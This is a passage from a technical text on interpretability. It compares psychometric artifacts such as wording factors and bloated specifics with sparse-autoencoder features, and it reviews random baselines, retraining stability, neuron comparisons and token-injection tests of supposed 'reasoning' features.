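Their remedy depends on its assumption of normality, and many analyses still use ordinary correlations. O'Connor, in *Cautions Regarding Item-Level Factor Analyses*, warns that rating scales with four to ten options have the same problem as yes/no items, because items with similar response distributions correlate more strongly whatever their content. He repeats the statistician Ira Bernstein's suggestion to compare the average responses to the items on each factor. If one factor contains the items that most people endorse and another contains the items that few do, the factors are probably statistical artifacts.

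### Wording factors

The Rosenberg self-esteem scale has ten statements, each rated on a four-point scale of agreement. Five are positive, such as "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself", and five are negative, such as "At times I think I am no good at all". Researchers reverse the scores of the negative statements so that a high score means high self-esteem. Mixing the two kinds guards against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. A person who strongly agrees with everything scores 25, halfway between the minimum of 10 and the maximum of 40.

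Rosenberg intended the scale to measure a single trait, but early factor analyses found that the positive and negative statements formed separate factors. Some researchers named these self-confidence and self-deprecation. Researchers then argued for more than fifty years about whether the split reflects something about self-esteem or only the wording of the statements.

Moksnes, Espnes and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Rosenberg self-esteem scale among Norwegian adolescents*, take the split to be substantive. They expected one factor to fit best, but two factors fit better in both of their samples (1,233 and 1,816 adolescents), and they interpret these as perceived personal competence and self-value. However, they compared only a one-factor and a two-factor model, and a wording effect would also make the two-factor model fit better. The names are also doubtful. One would expect self-efficacy,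 a person's belief that they can cope with difficulties, to be more closely related to the half they call self-competence in their table of correlations than to the half they call self-liking, but it was less closely related in both samples (0.39 against 0.53, and 0.50 against 0.64).

*Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error* (Vispoel, Lee and Chen, 2026) summarizes an analysis by Marsh and colleagues that supports the other side. Young people answered the Rosenberg scale four times between the start of 10th grade and a year after high school. Marsh and colleagues compared models by several measures, including an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is good. On that index, a model with a single self-esteem factor never scored above 0.767 at any one time, while a model that added separate factors for positive and negative wording always scored at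 least 0.996. They concluded that the scale measures one trait, along with response styles that persist over the years.

Fit alone, though, can't show whether an extra factor represents a method effect, a narrower trait within a broad one, or a mix of the two. García-Batista, Guerra-Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales*, note that researchers use the same models for method effects and narrower traits. The estimates don't distinguish these possibilities either.

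They favour an explanation based on the respondents rather than the items. Most respondents answer consistently, but a minority, estimated at between 4% and 20%, treat the negative statements as if they were positive. These people may be careless, inclined to agree, or confused by the wording, and their answers look the same in each case. Suppose both halves of the scale measured self-esteem perfectly, and a share s of people answered the negative half the wrong way round. If these people had the same average and spread of self-esteem as everyone else, the correlation between the halves, after reverse scoring, would be 1 − 2s. It would fall from 1 to 0.84 if s were 8%, and to 0.60 if s were 20%, while the statements within each half would still correlate perfectly with one another. A small minority can thus create a second factor that seems to apply to all respondents.

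García-Batista and colleagues tested this on 632 people in the Dominican Republic. They fitted models that split respondents into those whose answers to positive and negative statements agree after reverse scoring and those whose answers conflict, then removed the inconsistent group, about 8% of the sample. Removing the people identified by one method eliminated most of the wording variance, while removing those identified by another eliminated only part of it. The result is partly circular, since removing people for inconsistent answers is bound to make the remaining answers more consistent. Earlier work by Steinmann and colleagues provides independent evidence. Among children and adolescents in three countries, inconsistent respondents read less well and scored lower on reasoning. A wording factor can therefore correlate with real abilities without being a kind of self-esteem.

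How large are wording effects? Vispoel and colleagues measured them with a bifactor model, in which each answer x depends on the trait T, one wording factor W and an error e:

x = λT + γW + e

The numbers λ and γ are the item's loadings. Positive and negative items have separate wording factors, and none of the factors correlate with one another. In the study, 1,796 students completed a ten-item scale on physical appearance twice, a week apart. Wording accounted for 8.5% to 8.8% of the variance in total scores, split almost equally between positive and negative items. This share may differ for the Rosenberg scale. Although the share was small, leaving out the wording factors lowered the fit index for a single session from 0.966 to 0.829. The scale's usual reliability coefficient was 0.92, which includes consistent wording effects as accurate measurement.

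### Factors made of near-duplicate items

The psychologist Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specifics" for narrow factors that arise when a test asks nearly the same question several times. Every item has some variance that comes from its particular subject or phrasing. In a varied test, other items don't share this variance. But if a questionnaire on anxiety includes "I worry about missing trains", "I get nervous that I will miss my train" and "Before a train journey I fear being late", all three items share the variance that comes from asking about trains, and it forms a separate factor.

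A simple case shows why this is hard to notice. Let each item have a variance of 1, with 0.36 from anxiety, 0.36 specific to the item and 0.28 from error. Three varied items then correlate at 0.36 with one another, while three near-duplicates share the specific part as well and correlate at 0.72. The results for the sums of three items are:

| | Three varied items | Three near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
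| Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of the total with anxiety | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The repetitive scale looks much more reliable but measures anxiety less well. Only items from outside the group can show this, because the near-duplicates are almost bound to agree with one another. The difference between a factor produced by repetition and a real one is a matter of degree, since fear of travel might be a component of anxiety that deserves its own factor. The case for that would be stronger if the factor predicted something other than answers about trains, such as how often people avoid travelling.

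### Personality tests given to language models

Researchers now give questionnaires of this kind to language models and treat the scores as psychological profiles. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested whether the scores reflect traits or response sets. The study gave 56 models, 46 with open weights and ten proprietary, a 300-item personality inventory and 24 measures of risk preference, including questionnaires and choices between gambles. It compared their answers with those of 20,993 people who took the personality inventory and 1,507 who took the risk measures.

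The test depends on reverse-keyed items, for which agreement means less of the trait. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues describe an answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait, b a bias towards high or low answers, and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for forward-keyed and −1 for reverse-keyed items. Two imaginary respondents on a scale from 1 to 5, without noise, show the difference:

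| Respondent | θ | b | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who worries | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A model biased towards high numbers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give the same neuroticism score to a neurotic respondent and to one who tends to agree with any statement. If it also has reverse-keyed items, trait differences move the forward and reverse averages in opposite directions, while bias differences move them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents.

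For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five personality traits, the bias share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations for the remaining models were still clearly positive.

The same bias explains why such tests had looked reliable. Across the 29 measures, the average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, against −0.41 in people). On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which testers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, consistency was close to zero. The gambles did no better than the questionnaires, because many models chose options by label or position instead of payoffs. The pattern held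 in all ten ways of presenting the items, and negation in the reverse-keyed items did not explain it.

Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but on average their bias was still more than twice the average person's. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so a general tendency to agree can't be the cause. Meyer and colleagues don't identify the cause.

The percentages describe differences between models. If all 56 had the same strong trait, its variance would be zero and the bias share would be 100%, even though the trait was real. The estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, so that is unlikely here. Models may also have stable dispositions that these questionnaires can't detect, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a model. The study is still strong evidence against inferring a model's profile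 from a questionnaire with mostly forward-keyed items. A set of example texts in which "wait" always accompanies backtracking has the same weakness.

### Possible counterparts in a dictionary

Each of the three artifact factors has a plausible counterpart among learned features. The analogies below suggest what to check, but the psychometric results are not evidence that any particular feature is an artifact.

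| Artifact in a test | Possible counterpart in a dictionary (by analogy) | A first check |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty factor: items group by how many people pass them | Features group by firing rate, the share of tokens on which they are active | Compare firing rates between groups |
| Wording factor: items group by positive or negative phrasing | A feature follows a cue or format that usually accompanies the concept | Find texts in which cue and concept come apart |
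| Bloated specific: near-duplicate items form their own factor | Several features respond to the same token or mark | Count them as one piece of evidence |

A feature's firing rate corresponds to a test item's difficulty, and it matters when researchers group features by how often they fire together. The ceiling on phi applies to any pair of on/off variables. If one feature fires on 1% of tokens and another on 0.01%, their correlation can't exceed 0.10, even if the rarer feature fires only where the more common one does. A group of closely correlated features may therefore share little more than a similar firing rate, and a general feature and a specific one for the same subject may end up in different groups.

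Just as careless respondents can produce a wording factor, a small set of documents with an unusual layout, such as pages generated from one template, could produce a feature whose label seems to apply to the whole corpus. Removing those documents from the sample and checking the remaining activations would reveal this. The three features labelled as sentence-final full stops may be bloated specifics, since all three firing on a text is hardly more informative than one firing.

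The analogy weakens because dictionaries are much larger and sparser than factor-analysis solutions. A second factor in a ten-item scale contradicts the claim that the scale measures one thing, but an extra feature in a dictionary of 16,384 features for 3,584-dimensional activations contradicts no such claim, so the number of features is little help in identifying artifacts. Sparsity also makes correlations less informative. Two features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, but never on the same one, have a correlation of −0.001, almost the same as two unrelated features. Tetrachoric correlations are not an obvious remedy, because there is no reason to think that a normally distributed quantity underlies a feature that is nearly always zero.

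Researchers who study learned dictionaries can test the effect of form more directly than psychologists can. Psychologists can't ask someone the same question in twenty wordings and expect independent answers, because people remember, tire and try to be consistent. They have to infer the effect of form from correlations across many respondents. A language model can process each version of a text in a fresh context, so researchers can change the wording and measure how the feature's activation changes. They still have to make sure that the new wording keeps the meaning, which is easy when they move a comma and much harder when they rephrase an argument.

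## Checking the dictionary against random baselines and retraining

High scores for a dictionary mean little on their own, because some of them would be almost as high if the dictionary, or even the language model, had learned nothing. Each of the following controls replaces one part of the system with random values and keeps the rest:

| Control | What becomes random | What stays the same | What it means if the result hardly changes |
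|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | The language model's weights | The text, its tokens and the SAE's training | The score may reflect the text and not what the model learned |
| Frozen decoder | The features' directions | The model and the trained encoder | The score does not depend on learned directions |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine where each feature fires | The model and the trained decoder | The score does not depend on learned activation patterns |
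| Retraining | The SAE's starting values | Everything else | The result does not depend on one run's starting values |

An unchanged result counts against the dictionary in the first three controls but in its favor after retraining. None of the four controls distinguishes surface-form features from semantic ones, so a dictionary that passes them all may still consist largely of surface-form features.

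### A dictionary for an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized copies. In one copy, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the other weights. A third was the model before training. As a further control, they used the trained model but gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

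A language model then labelled 100 features from each dictionary. To score a label, it was given texts with certain tokens marked and predicted from the label alone whether the feature fired on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained model and the randomized copies overlapped, while the control with changing embeddings scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider at the smallest sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

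How can a random network produce features that are easy to label? It still gives each token a fixed embedding. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the embeddings of different tokens are almost perpendicular and easy to tell apart. Random layers do not erase this structure. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

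Wx = (WD)z

The sparse list z is the same but now comes with different directions, which an SAE can learn instead. Since common tokens are worth a feature of their own, many of the dictionary's features become token detectors, and a label such as "the word 'wait'" predicts very well when they activate. The control with changing embeddings supports this account, because it keeps the trained weights and removes only the fixed link between token and vector, and scores fall to near chance. Heap and colleagues also found in small simulations that a random network can make its input look sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect matters more.

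They suggest measuring how abstract the features are as well as how easy they are to label. Their measure is the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "wait" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the randomized copies it was generally lower and did not rise. So the dictionaries did differ, in a way that the label scores missed.

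Entropy is useful for finding token detectors, but high entropy is not evidence that a feature represents a concept. It was consistently high in the control with changing embeddings, where features had no stable token to follow.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the labelling pipeline. This explanation is plausible, since token detectors are the easiest features to describe and predict. Even if it is correct, the practical conclusion still holds, because people who rely on these scores use the same kind of pipeline. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

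### What an average label score leaves out

An average also hides differences between features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. These features matter most when someone uses the dictionary to explain an output. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on a given input, although each dictionary had at least 4,000 features. An average that counts every feature equally gives those ten almost no weight.

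Rare features cause a different problem because a random sample may contain no examples of them. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case a label that mentions only Socrates would make no errors. Sampling texts on which the feature fires avoids this problem.

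### Random parts inside the dictionary

Reconstruction is an even weaker guide than label scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. The reconstructions from four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, top-k, recovered 43%.

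The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct most of the variation while missing most of the features. But frequency doesn't fully explain the missed features. When all directions were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a related design that fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number at each token, recovered three out of 3,200 with an explained variance of about 67%. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones.

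Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so the researchers compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. The frozen decoder baseline keeps its random directions throughout training, and the frozen encoder baseline keeps its random input weights. The soft-frozen decoder baseline lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. In the main results, a baseline scored close to the trained dictionary, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

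Sparse probing measures how accurately the feature that best separates texts with and without a concept can classify them, and guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing changes features at a token such as "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone. No single baseline came close on everything, as the results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

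| Score | Trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is a much weaker control than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction learned during training. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only 0.02 to a given concept, so a soft-frozen feature can point towards the concept nearly thirty times as strongly. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 still allows a component of 0.31, and lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. The similar editing scores therefore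 do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones. The fully frozen decoder tests this more fairly, and it did clearly worse at editing.

Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, which determines where a feature fires. Label scores and probing depend only on where features fire, so a good label score for a frozen decoder may reflect real learning in the encoder. Only the frozen encoder baseline removes learned activation patterns. Roughly 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7, while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. That gap is substantial, but 30% is still a lot for features whose firing patterns depend on random weights.

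The number of features may be part of the reason. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in photographs. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for their number. Some of the probing tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a program's programming language, can also be solved from surface form alone, so even if features clearly outperformed the baselines, that would not show that they respond to meaning.

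An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it makes none of the intended changes but leaves all other facts alone. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for its trained counterpart. In that model, the editing test hardly distinguishes a working dictionary from a broken one.

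Saying that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries also overstates the overall result. Across 30 comparisons with three seeds each, trained dictionaries were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at one-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20. SAEs do learn something that these baselines lack, but common scores reflect it only weakly. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

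One could argue in defence of SAEs that features carry meaning in groups even where single directions are arbitrary. Probing with five features partly tests this, and the best baselines trailed by 3.0% to 7.9%. But the defence concedes that single directions can be arbitrary, which is a problem because researchers usually label and steer features one at a time.

### Retraining and matching features

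An SAE starts from random values set by a seed. Researchers can retrain it with another seed and check which features recur. Features have no fixed order, so researchers match them by direction, usually using cosine similarity. Under the simplest rule, a feature recurs if any feature in the other dictionary has a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A stricter approach pairs features one to one to maximize total similarity.

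The two rules can disagree. Suppose features A and B in one run have similarities of 0.95 and 0.75 to feature C in another run, and 0.20 and 0.10 to feature D in that same run. The simple rule counts both A and B as recurring because both resemble C. One-to-one matching pairs A with C and B with D, which leaves B without a close match and gives an average similarity of 0.525. Such disagreements seem rare in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two approaches gave nearly identical sets of matched features.

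Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that such comparisons should be a standard part of evaluation. They use the average similarity of one-to-one pairs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three runs at each of three sparsity levels and counted a feature as stable only if it recurred in both of the other runs. Their results and those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 runs, all concern top-k dictionaries, but the numbers measure different things:

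| Work | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Average similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Average share of other runs in which a feature recurs | About 0.75 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Share of features that recur in both other runs | 64%, 56% and 3.4% with 64, 128 and 256 active features |

The 0.80 figure is somewhat optimistic, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Part of the collapse at 256 active features comes from the 69% of features that never fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. SAEs have no general recurrence rate, so anyone using a dictionary needs the rate for that dictionary's design and settings.

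Chance matches are not a concern at a threshold of 0.7. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles among its own features, none of its features matched. Stable features also fired on the same tokens as their counterparts, with a median correlation of 0.90. But the runs saw the training data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match. Features that fire on the same tokens may also affect the model differently.

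Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Firing rate ranked such pairs correctly 61% of the time, and six statistics combined did so 87% of the time. The researchers had expected crowded features to be less stable, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction while a crowded region would leave more freedom. Perhaps crowded regions contain material so important for reconstruction that every run learns features for it, but the researchers did not test whether that material is form or meaning.

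### Why recurring features can still be surface features

Retraining changes the starting values but keeps the corpus, the tokenizer and the loss, so the pressures that produce a feature for a common word are the same in every run. Features that fire often also tend to match more closely across runs. In the study by Song and colleagues, matched features that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while those that fired more than 26,700 times per million averaged 0.96. A detector for "the" or for line breaks is therefore very likely to reappear after retraining.

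A stable feature can still be a surface feature, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were surface features more often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and in 11.3% of those of stable ones. However, the unstable features were largely rare triggers such as word fragments, while the stable ones ranged from single words to concepts with many wordings, so a detector for "wait" would fit in the stable group. Recurrence is evidence of reliability, which Campbell and Fiske distinguish from validity, and a "wait" detector that recurs in all 96 runs still does not represent backtracking.

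A feature that fails to recur may still reflect something real. Suppose a model represents a topic in three dimensions and one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no feature recurs at a threshold of 0.7, although both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in real dictionaries, where unstable features changed from run to run but stayed within largely the same region of the activation space. Individually, these features mattered little. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even though four times as many were removed to allow for their lower firing rate.

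Some researchers conclude that SAE features are a convenient description and that we shouldn't expect a unique set. Song and colleagues reply that exploratory work can use features from a single run, but that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability. This distinction seems reasonable. For a rare concept, though, low recurrence across runs may only mean that the dictionary had too little capacity or data to converge on a direction. It is a reason to withhold a claim about that feature, but not to deny that the model represents the concept.

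### Neurons as a comparison

A model's own neurons need no dictionary, so they don't vary with an SAE's seed. The usual objection to using them is that one neuron responds to many unrelated things, like the one Bricken and colleagues described. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output on each occasion, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using the neurons in its feed-forward layers as using SAE features.

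*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. If an SAE feature does no better than the best neuron on the same task, the dictionary has added little for that task.

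Researchers still disagree about how sparse neurons are. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes them as sparse and predictable, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. A full explanation of one output could therefore involve too many neurons to read.

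Neurons can also follow surface form. Shone and Dunlap show one that adds the name "John" whether the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer, though the two share hardly any meaning. Using neurons removes the uncertainty that comes from training a dictionary, but each neuron still needs the same tests of form and meaning as a learned feature.

### A short procedure

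The cost is manageable for a dictionary of moderate size. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU. A reasonable sequence is:

1. Retrain the SAE with at least two new seeds, shuffling the data if possible. Report the matching rule, the threshold and the share of features that recur at each level of firing rate. If retraining is too expensive, crowding and the other single-run statistics give a rough estimate, preferably after checking them on a similar model.
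2. Train the same SAE on a copy of the model with all weights randomized, including the embeddings. Report label scores and token entropy for both models, layer by layer.
3. Train versions with a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder on the same data, with several seeds. Report the gap for each score separately, along with the score that guessing or an edit with no effect would get.
4. Run the best single neurons from the same layer on the same tasks, choosing them on one set of texts and testing them on another.
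5. Break label scores down by firing rate and by share of total activation, and report how many features never fire.

A high score should not count as evidence for the dictionary if a random baseline scores nearly as high. Features that recur when the dictionary is retrained can go on to the tests with cues. The others should stay out of any monitoring or steering tool for now, but a rare feature with an important label may justify training a larger dictionary, or one on more relevant text, to see whether the feature becomes stable.

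## Testing whether surface cues alone activate the feature

A feature that reappears after retraining may still respond to a word that accompanies a concept rather than to the concept itself. The quickest test is to give the model the word without the concept and check whether the feature fires.

### Writing down the claim and its rivals

A label such as "reasoning" is vague enough to fit almost any result, so the claim should be written down before the test. It should specify the concept, the texts that count as examples of it, and the surface rules that would explain the same top activations. It also helps to specify which languages and subjects the claim covers, and whether the concept applies to a word, a sentence or a whole passage. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the control texts must preserve whatever should stay the same under the claim.

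*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a small study of GPT-2 small, contains two good examples of rival rules. Its author ran 70 short texts in seven categories through the model and looked for features that fired strongly on only one category. The best feature for mathematics seemed to fire on operators such as "+" and "=", and the best one for Python code on "):" and keywords such as "for" and "in". The author calls this suggestive and did not quantify it. A stricter test would use texts in which the symbols and the subject come apart, and these are easy to write:

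| Label | Rival surface rule | The form without the concept | The concept without the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | The word "wait" | "Please wait by the entrance" | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" |
| Mathematics | Operators such as "+" and "=" | "Music + dinner = a good evening" | "Seven and five make twelve" |
| Python code | "):" and words such as "in" | "(see the note in the appendix):" | "import math" |

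*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets written criteria for ruling out explanations based on surface form. A language model reads ten texts that strongly activate a feature, without seeing the activation values. The feature passes if one concept explains at least six of the texts and no single rule about form is sufficient. Rules about form can be based on exact words, fixed phrases, named entities, boilerplate, markup, punctuation or local syntax. In an ordinary token-level dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B, 172 of 1,000 randomly chosen features passed.

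When a concept and a surface rule explain the texts equally well, this procedure favours the surface rule, which is a sensible default. But a judge who sees only activating texts can't confirm the concept. A feature that fires on several unrelated phrases might also pass as semantic, because no single surface rule covers them all.

### Cheap screens

Researchers can recognize some token detectors from activations they have already collected. Ma and colleagues measured the share of a feature's activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens and the entropy of its activation across tokens. They left out tokens that occur fewer than five times.

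Suppose 90% of a feature's activation falls on "wait" and 1% on each of ten other tokens. Its top-30 share is 100% and its entropy is 0.8 bits. A feature whose activation is spread evenly over 100 tokens has a top-30 share of 30% and an entropy of 6.6 bits. Among the candidate reasoning features that Ma and colleagues considered, between 30% and 78% had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens, depending on the model, layer and texts.

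Cho and colleagues looked at the single top token instead. In GPT-2 small, it accounted for 92% of the activation of features that passed their single-token checks and 34% of the activation of other features. They acknowledge that this gap follows largely from the checks. Comparing the top token with the automatic labels is more informative, because the checks did not use the labels. The label contained the top token for 64% of single-token features and 8% of the others. Reading the label is therefore a useful screen too, but it would miss about a third of the single-token features.

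These screens help decide which features to test first. They can't rule out that a feature responds only to surface cues, because a feature that detects a long phrase, or any of a hundred words typical of textbooks, also spreads its activation over many tokens.

### Inserting the cue into unrelated text

Token injection tests directly whether a cue is enough to activate a feature. Ma and colleagues proceeded in five steps:

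1. They ran 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, a general corpus, through the model. They cut each text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it. The 100 features with the largest standardized difference between the two sets became the candidates.
2. For each candidate, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's mean activation. They did the same for pairs and triples of consecutive tokens.
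3. They inserted some of the top-ranked items into 500 texts from the Pile: three tokens, two pairs or one triple. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing random words, and adding them along with the words that usually precede them.
4. They compared the feature's highest activation in these texts with its highest activation in 500 untouched ones.
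5. They classified the feature by whichever of the eight ways had the largest effect.

The measure of effect is Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean with the cue − mean without it) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. If injection raises a feature's mean activation from 1 to 3 and s is 2.5, then d is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. The classification also requires statistical significance, but with 500 texts in each group, any d of 0.2 or more is significant, so in practice the class depends on the size of d.

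The reasoning texts came from two collections. One, s1K-1.1, has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions written out by language models. The other, General Inquiry, has about 6,000 questions on many subjects with step-by-step answers. Combining these with seven layers from three models gives 14 main configurations and 1,400 candidates, some of which appear in both collections:

| Class | Largest d | Candidates |
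|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | 364 (26%) |

Ma and colleagues emphasize that 45% to 90% of the candidates in each main configuration were at least weakly token-driven, but the threshold for that label, a d of 0.2, is low. If activations were normally distributed, a random text with the cue would activate the feature more strongly than a random text without it 56% of the time at a d of 0.2, compared with 50% by chance and 71% at a d of 0.8. Large effects are therefore better evidence that a feature responds to a cue, and they occurred in 23% to 66% of candidates.

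The full study has 22 configurations. Six of the other eight cover three more models, and two repeat the test on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different ways of ranking the candidates. Results varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Large effect | At least a weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% to 66% | 72% to 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% to 54% | 45% to 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% to 46% | 59% to 77% |
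| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% to 37% | 67% to 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% to 8% | 43% to 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% to 2% | 43% to 56% |

Under the two alternative rankings, inserted tokens had at least a weak effect on 95% and 96% of candidates, so the choice of ranking does not explain the result. The Gemma 2 models are an exception, because inserting a few tokens seldom had a large effect on their candidates. On this evidence, it would be wrong to claim that most "reasoning features" in these models are word detectors.

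In the other models, the effect is often large. In 8 of the 14 main configurations, injecting three tokens out of 64 had a larger average effect on the features than the average difference between reasoning and ordinary text that had made them candidates.

Ma and colleagues also report that in one layer of Gemma 3 12B, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 found on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few features with very large activations probably account for most of the agreement between the means.

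Configurations with a higher average top-30 share did not respond more strongly to injection. The configuration with the lowest average share, 0.40, had 90 candidates that responded, while the one with the highest, 0.71, had 64. Across the 14 main configurations, the average share and the average effect of injection correlate at −0.52, probably because the General Inquiry answers are formulaic, which raises the share for all their candidates. A comparison between configurations is weak evidence about individual features, but it is a reason not to apply one cut-off to different corpora.

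### Could the injection test overstate the effect of cues?

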